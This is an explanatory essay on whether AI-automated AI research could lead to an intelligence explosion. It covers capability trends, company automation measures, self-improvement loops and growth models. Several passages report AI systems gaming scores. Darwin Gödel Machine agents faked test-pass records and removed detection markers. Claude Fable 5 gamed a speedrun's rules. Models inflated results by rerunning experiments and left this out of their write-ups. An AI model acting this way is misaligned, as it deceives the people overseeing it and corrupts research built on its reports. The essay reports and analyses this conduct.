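Kaplan also warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches a model much of what makes it useful. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much this matters for models with public weights. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the speed of the best public models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). About half of the best public models' progress would therefore have continued without any improvement in loss.

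Loss can also improve faster than ability. The Epoch index shows far less than a sevenfold change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason, which METR suggested on 5 December 2026. Models may differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they answer. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, while most benchmarks let it work at length, so a large improvement in loss could bring a smaller improvement in benchmark scores. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual research.

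### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics produced the most sudden results of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

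Steady improvement in AI's mathematical ability, without a jump, could have produced much the same count. Problems stay on such a list because many good mathematicians have tried them and failed, so they are all somewhat beyond what people could do. A system that is gradually catching up with people therefore solves none of them for years.

Suppose the difficulty of the 100 problems follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and a system's ability rises by 10 points every six months.

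| Ability | Problems within reach | New in the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 16 | 14 |
| 100 | 50 | 34 |

The number of new solutions goes from 2 to 14 to 34 in successive half-years, although the system improved by the same amount each time. As with the Atlantic flight, steady improvement brings success only once it passes a threshold, and here the hundred problems have slightly different thresholds. Copying makes the rise more sudden, because a company can set copies of a new model to work on all hundred problems in the same week, whereas a mathematician may need years to learn the background to one.

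By the same arithmetic, the count will eventually fall as the easier problems on the list run out, even if AI is still improving. A count of solved problems is good evidence of what AI can do, but not of how fast it is changing. The underlying progress here probably wasn't perfectly steady either. Pachocki links the start of OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which came out of the rapid fall in loss in 2026.

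### How far a doubled pace is from an explosion

A jump adds progress once, while an acceleration changes the rate. An explosion here means years of progress in months, perhaps ten times the old pace. On the available measures, AI progress has accelerated at least once, in 2024, and probably again at Anthropic since late 2025, possibly with an additional jump at Mythos. None of these comes near a tenfold pace on the index of abilities. The sevenfold change in loss is closer, but it covers less than a year at one company and has a plausible ordinary explanation.

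A doubling may still imply a much larger change inside the company. Ajeya Cotra works this out in steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She is at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute. Call their contributions to the yearly growth *a* and *c*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, the contribution of better methods has to rise to 2*a* + *c*, which is

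2 + *c*/*a*

times what it was. If compute used to contribute half as much as methods, that is 2.5 times, and if it contributed equally, 3 times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, so tripling it through researchers' work alone takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine.

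She then raises the figure to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. That is some support, although people often misjudge how much faster a tool makes them. By her estimate, a tenfold gain in researchers' work only doubles progress, so much of the gain does not turn into faster progress.

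An intelligence explosion requires faster progress to produce still faster progress, and a single doubling is little evidence of that. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the assessment made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that the pace will then keep rising by itself. If experiments had been a strict bottleneck, the extra work could not have doubled the pace, because compute was growing no faster than before. The doubling therefore rules out the strongest form of Kelly's argument as it applies to AI research, but experiments could still become the limit at four or eight times the old pace. Even if the pace does not keep rising by itself, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

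## Can AI systems do the research and correction that people do now?

To automate AI research fully, AI would have to do everything researchers do, which falls roughly into six steps: choosing a question, proposing an idea, writing code, running experiments, spotting errors, and judging what the results mean. By late 2026, AI did most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments at the leading companies. Success at the other steps is harder to assess because it is often a matter of judgement.

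### How companies measure automation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things at AI companies: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and where the computing power goes. To measure AI's share of the research, Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

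As of August 2026, Claude worked at AL4 on about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. The 26% is therefore Claude's estimate of its own share, and a bias in its judgement could affect every category. The cut-off may also explain part of the steep rise. A task on which people gradually intervene less isn't counted until it reaches AL4, much as an exact-match test gives no credit for an almost correct answer.

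OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much people use the agents, not how much the agents achieve.

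OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by phase of research. Every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share.

### Writing code and running experiments

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports that most people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly use them to write tests too.

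AI also fixes technical problems that hold up experiments. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them.

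Anthropic gives each new model the same small research exercise. The model receives code that trains a small neural network and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

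Some of this work contributes directly to AI development. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's improvements to low-level code for graphics processors (GPUs), together with other efforts, cut the cost of running its models by 20%, allowing 25% more output for the same money. It also reported that Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the instructions as fairly underspecified. This is close to one AI building another, though Luna was not Sol's successor.

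In a note on measuring AI research ability, METR (2026) cautions that AI contributions are hard to compare with human effort, and that successes are more likely to be reported than failures. An example from Anthropic shows why the comparison is hard. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would have done otherwise, so it did not save four years of human work.

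### Why eight times more code is not eight times more research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the increase might mean for research as a whole. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

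Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics. Let *C* be the amount of code compared with before AI, *E* the amount of everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and communicating, and β the share of time that used to go to coding. Research output is then

*C*^β × *E*^(1 − β)

times what it was. If coding took half the time, code grows eightfold and nothing else changes, output grows by √8, or about 2.8 times. The answer depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at one half after asking around. With 30% it would be 1.9 times, and with 70% it would be 4.3 times.

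The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied this assumption while keeping total code output at eight times the old level.

| Can code replace other work? | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Partly | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

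The last column hardly changes because the eightfold figure already reflects how people chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to the other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce so much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up can produce the same amount.

The data also rule out the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs fixed amounts of code and other work. In that case, even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work. They could finish twice as many projects and use twice as much code, but not eight times as much.

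All this assumes that each line of code is as useful as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though with only ten developers the uncertainty was large. If the same holds at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the estimate of research output falls to roughly twice its old level. People also use AI to write code they barely need. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some people may also write more code because it has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

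Research also needs computing power, so this speeds up the company's overall research by less than 2.5 times. Kwa cites a rule of thumb that estimates the overall speed-up by raising the gain in researchers' output to the power 0.55. Even his higher figure of 2.8 for that gain then gives an overall speed-up of only about 1.8. That fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace. Some months later, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled.

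### Systems that improve by trial against a score

When a program can score the results, AI can already propose changes, test them and keep the best without a person reviewing each one. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this for computer code.

1. People write a starting program, mark the parts that the system may change, and write an evaluator that scores any version.
2. The system selects some earlier programs and shows them to language models, which propose changes.
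3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into a database, from which the next round starts.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also achieved a 23% speedup in one calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a self-improvement loop, but a weak one. If every generation of models cut the training time by another 1%, it would take 69 generations to halve it.

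Such a system optimises whatever the evaluator measures. Terence Tao and other mathematicians later used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem in which certain distances between points had to be equal. Their evaluator accepted distances that differed by a tiny amount. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, which made the differences small enough to be accepted. The mathematicians saw that this was not a solution, but the score did not show it.

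The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar loop to a coding agent's own code. The agent consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies a record of its failures and rewrites part of its program. The new version then attempts a set of programming problems and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The archive keeps even mediocre versions because one may lead to a much better descendant.

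After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%, and its score on a second test rose from 14% to 31%. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it now produced several solutions and chose among them. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes instead, progress levelled off sooner. This is some evidence that the agents became better at improving agents as well as at programming.

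However, the underlying language model never changed. Liu and colleagues use the word "improver" for everything that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent took over proposing and applying changes, but people had fixed the tests and the rule for selecting agents.

It also gamed its score. Some agents falsely claimed to have run tests and wrote fake records of the tests passing. The researchers asked the system to fix this, and measured success using markers in the records that revealed false claims. One agent removed the markers and got a perfect score. A heuristic in Eurisko did much the same in the 1980s when it credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

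Newer models are much better at this kind of search. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had AI agents without internet access try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but the winning techniques all resembled published ones. In a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 set a record and gamed the rules.

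Agents can also choose their own experiments when the final score is clear. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

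### Rediscovering a method

Finding an idea that changes how models learn is harder than tuning a given program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can do the harder task. Epoch AI chose a recent training technique called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked two models that had never seen SDPO to improve on a strong older method. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to think of a technique, program it, run the experiments and write up the results.

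GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the older method, apparently by copying techniques it had access to. The figure is 35% if we ignore that Sol's technique made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models claimed more than they had achieved. They reran nearly identical experiments and reported the best results, which made luck look like progress. If a useless method's score varies by about 1 point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Both recognised in their reasoning that rerunning would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

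The models also had trouble carrying out an idea they already had. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique, without citing its source. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the original even when given the text of the paper.

This comparison covers one technique, and the human result is a published success. Researchers try many ideas that never become papers, and some people would also have failed with 3,000 hours of GPU time. The inflated claims are more worrying for a research loop without people. A researcher who read the experiments carefully could discard the false gains, but an automated system that trusted the write-ups would build its next round on them.

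### What the original authors thought

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the fixed score as well. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the characters that a language model can adopt, and the other was how to detect when tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for running costs, a separate budget for experiments, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

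The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, almost without help. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' early ideas similar to their own first approaches.

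The agents failed mainly because they dropped good ideas too soon. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated negative results as final, and settled for weaker ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents used less than half of their running budget. One reviewer objected that the agent had failed a few times to use a model's internal signals and then concluded that no such signal could work.

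The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed the fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. The agents could spot smaller mistakes, though. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to overturn the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

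Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it, just as the models discussed earlier were better at checking answers than at producing them. If so, companies could train AI systems to do research by having an AI judge grade their work. But both papers the AI judged were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports no sign that the agents misrepresented their results, whereas Epoch AI did find signs of this. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. The team published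 the reviews and many of the records so that others could check its conclusions.

Other venues have accepted papers written by AI, but acceptance is weaker evidence of good research than it seems. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of at least one acceptance to announce.

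### Who chooses what to do next?

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude in early 2026 when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. The best model from November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

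With 129 cases, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the improvement is probably real. But the selection favours the models, as Anthropic acknowledges. A model could often improve on an expert's worst decisions and still be worse than the expert overall.

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models earned 65% of the available marks in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though the two named in the title led Epoch AI's index of abilities.

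Chen and colleagues split the problem of setting research directions into checking whether a result is good and deciding what is worth checking. Better verifiers could help with the first part, but no verifier for results can determine what is worth checking.

### Who catches the mistakes?

To run the loop without people, AI must also find the errors that people find now. At OpenAI, over six months in 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If, for example, agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks with this help and 40% without it, a project that required five such tasks to succeed would do so about a third of the time with help and 1% without it.

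The need for human help is shrinking, though. Anthropic says its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year. In May 2026, Claude succeeded without correction on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude.

AI also reviews the code that AI writes. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is a useful addition to human review, but it can't yet replace it because it would have missed the other two thirds. The AI programmer and the AI reviewer may also share a blind spot, as KataGo and its copy did.

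AI already does nearly all the checking for dangerous actions by agents. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system examined over a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 conversations a week, of which AI selects about 50 for a person to see. This is still human correction, but it works only for problems that the monitors can recognise, and they check for harmful behaviour, not for experiments that support the wrong conclusion.

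### Does self-improvement lose something every round?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects problems like these to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that an explosion is possible only if AI can keep improving AI, each improvement makes the next one larger, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He accepts that AI is becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

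One obstacle is that AI is best at improving a single number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for better network designs, but AutoML never changed his job.

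Another obstacle is that each extra agent helps less than the last. A researcher gets a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same limit, partly because copies of a model tend to have similar ideas. He also expects people to keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which he considers a smaller but permanent obstacle.

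The opposing case comes from 22 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their September 2026 paper. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Because AI systems can be copied, automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would help build even better ones. The researchers consider the same kinds of friction as Lambert, including diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, and find preliminary evidence that this feedback could overcome them. They report that some experts expect full automation within a few years.

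The paper recommends that governments prepare now by placing auditors inside AI companies, requiring reports on how much research is automated, and developing ways to limit how fast capabilities grow. Senior scientists at two of the companies involved signed it, although their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is right.

Much depends on whether a million copies of an AI system can do as much research as a million people. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an important idea. A thousand copies would have a 63% chance of finding it if their chances are independent, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance if they all think alike. The models in the self-training experiments wrote a narrow range of questions, which supports Lambert here. But in Anthropic's experiment with weak and strong models, agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings still far outperformed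 two people.

Friction alone doesn't prevent acceleration either. If each improvement would lead to one 1.5 times as large without friction, the process still speeds up when friction removes a fifth of every gain, but fades when it removes two fifths. Lambert gives good reasons to expect losses but doesn't estimate their size. He wrote that it was unclear what models would master in 2026 apart from coding and using computers, but models have since solved dozens of famous problems in mathematics.

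Anthropic answers doubts about judgement differently, arguing that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on the open-ended research at which their agents failed. If choosing directions is 5% of the work and people keep doing it at their present speed, having AI do the rest could still make research up to 20 times faster, not counting the time that experiments take.

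## Would AI-run research produce an explosion or fade out?

If AI takes over all of AI research, including the choice of directions, each improvement in AI has two opposing effects. It is equivalent to adding researchers, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. Economists have a standard equation for this, in which whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers.

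### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how technology grows. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling *A* halves the computing power a given result requires, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. Then

rate of increase of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β),

where δ is a constant. λ is the gain from extra researchers. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers get about 1.5 times as much done, because they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the software becomes four times as efficient, the same researchers improve it by only half as large a percentage each year as before.

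With a fixed human staff, progress therefore slows down. But if AI does the research, *L* is the computing power *C* that runs the AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency *A*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many of them. As Ord shows, putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

rate of increase of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β).

If *C* stays fixed, each doubling of *A* multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

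*r* = λ / β

is above 1. This *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort.

Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two quantities pass 1 at the same point but differ everywhere else. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the usual *r* is 2 and Ord's is 1.3. Below, *r* has its usual meaning.

Ord also points out that *A* measures efficiency, not intelligence, so the equation describes an explosion of labour. Because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, he regards the model as something of a lower bound.

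### Why *r* just above 1 is not sudden

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes six months and λ is 0.6. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 19% shorter | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 45 months |
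| 1 | 0.60 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 15 months | 100 months |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so ten doublings equal a little more than seven years of recent progress. At *r* = 2, the AI researchers make this progress in just over two years, and the last doubling takes four weeks. At *r* = 1.2, they need almost four years, which is fast but hardly sudden.

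An explosion needs roughly ten times the starting pace. This example reaches that pace after 29 months at *r* = 2, but takes almost seven years at *r* = 1.2, and something else might well have changed by then.

The timing also depends on λ. With *r* still at 2, the ten doublings take 20 months if λ is 1 and 35 months if it is 0.4. Estimates of λ are rough. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 0.4 from work on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. It also considers values from 0.25 to 1. Halving the first doubling time halves every figure in the last two columns.

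Nor does *r* below 1 mean that progress has to fade. The table keeps computing power fixed. If computing power keeps growing, the same equation makes software growth settle at

*r* / (1 − *r*)

doublings for each doubling of computing power. At *r* = 0.8 that is four. If the AI researchers' computing power doubled every year, their software would eventually double every three months, twice as fast as at the start of the example. It fades only if the supply of computing power stops growing.

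Cunningham and colleagues connect the two through money, adding loops in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make the AI better still. These loops can push a process over the threshold that software alone would not reach, but they're slower because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes time.

### Generation time and Ord's theorem

When *r* is above 1, the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. In the example with *r* = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 32 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, since some limit will intervene first. He traces the infinity to an assumption in the model that few people would defend.

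The equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain instantly speeds up the next one. Real self-improvement comes in rounds. Researchers find a better recipe, the company trains a model with it, and the new model goes to work on the next recipe. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, as biologists do with populations. He proves that *A* grows past every limit by some finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

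1. The generation times of all the rounds, infinitely many of them, add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds do not add up to a finite total.

The proof has three cases. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, *A* can never rise by more than that total. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date and raise *A* beyond every level.

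Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on add up to 2 years, so they meet the first condition. Rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail it because they shorten too slowly. A million of them take about 14 years, and the total keeps growing without limit. If rounds have a fixed minimum length, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains from each round. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would eventually overtake any exponential without becoming infinite at any date.

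The theorem describes what happens in the limit, not how fast it happens. Ord's own examples show this once we put numbers in. In one process, the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓ years and so on, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. *A* never reaches infinity in finite time, but starting from 1 it grows to a number with over 600 digits in about two years. In another process, the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with the *n*th lasting 1/*n*^1.01 years and adding only 1/*n* to *A*. This process reaches infinity, but only after about a century, so the first is more worrying over the next decade.

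Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. The loops that feed AI research take from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips, and the quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times shrank, settle into a fast exponential when they could shrink no further, and finally level off. He adds that even a steady speed-up could be dangerous, because research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

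He also concludes that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth is heading for infinity or rule it out, because both conditions concern the entire future of the process. Measured returns above or below the threshold are therefore only limited evidence.

### How researchers estimate *r*

We still have to estimate *r* from the historical record. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled over the same years.

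Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, did this in 2024 for several kinds of software. They got about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on these figures in 2025 to argue that a software-only explosion was plausible. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give more recent central estimates, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, but they attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence.

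For language models, the estimates are so uncertain that dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research inputs can give almost any answer. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth, including 3-fold a year for pretraining and 10-fold a year for all of training. Staff at the leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

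| Efficiency growth per year | Growth of research effort per year | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3-fold (as fast as chips) | 0.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.5-fold (as fast as staff) | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.3-fold (as fast as chips) | 1.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.5-fold (as fast as staff) | 2.5 |

A proper estimate would weight staff, experiments and AI researchers by what a company spends on each, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

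The September paper from GovAI uses Ho and Whitfill's range to calculate that, after full automation and with no other bottleneck, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. That is much faster than the example above, but the two are compatible. If the first doubling took three months and λ were 1, the pace would reach tenfold after 10 months at *r* = 1.9 and after 25 months at *r* = 1.2. So even people who agree about *r* can disagree by years about when a dramatic change would come.

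*r* may also change. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others, and they show how this can produce a "growth spurt" that stops. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The total cost falls by slightly less than half. Progress looks explosive while the first process is improving, then stalls until AI can help with the other.

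### Experiments

The equation has no separate term for experiments, which need computers that AI researchers can't create just by thinking. How much this matters depends on how far labour can replace computing power. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, a thousand times as many researchers with the same computers achieve nothing extra. If output grows with the square root of each, they achieve about 32 times as much. If labour substitutes for computing power even more easily, extra researchers can keep raising output without limit.

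Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour can substitute for computing power at the leading AI companies, and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so an explosion could happen. The other model accounts for the growing demands of experiments near the size of the largest models. It finds that labour and computing power are strong complements, in which case an explosion probably could not happen.

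The contradiction arises from different definitions of an experiment. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can train twice as many small models of a given ability, so small experiments, like AI researchers, need less computing power. But a full-scale test uses a large part of the company's computers however good the software is, so software improvements don't increase the number of such tests. Whether AI-run research would produce an explosion therefore depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. They already do to some extent, as the GovAI paper notes, and AI researchers might get better at extrapolating from them. Whitfill and Wu had only rough data on wages and research computing, and they plan randomised trials to get a firmer answer.

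Anthropic's doubled pace already counts against fixed proportions, as noted earlier, though experiments could still become the limit later.

### Training time, stubborn tasks and data from the world

Large training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly any improvement that needs a new model can arrive. If every doubling in the *r* = 2 example needs one round of at least three months, the ten doublings take 36 months instead of 28. Growth continues, but after the fourth doubling it is only exponential, unless each round starts to bring more than one doubling.

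Companies could shorten training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. It can also keep improving the same model after pretraining, which takes less time, though nobody knows how far that can go.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speed-up. If people must still do 5% of the work, as in the earlier example of choosing directions, research can become at most 20 times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of AI improvement. More efficient AI supplies more labour for the tasks it can already do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the example above, halving that share to 2.5% would raise the limit from 20 times to 40. An explosion therefore needs capability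 to keep improving, which the equation for *A* doesn't describe. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments and training.

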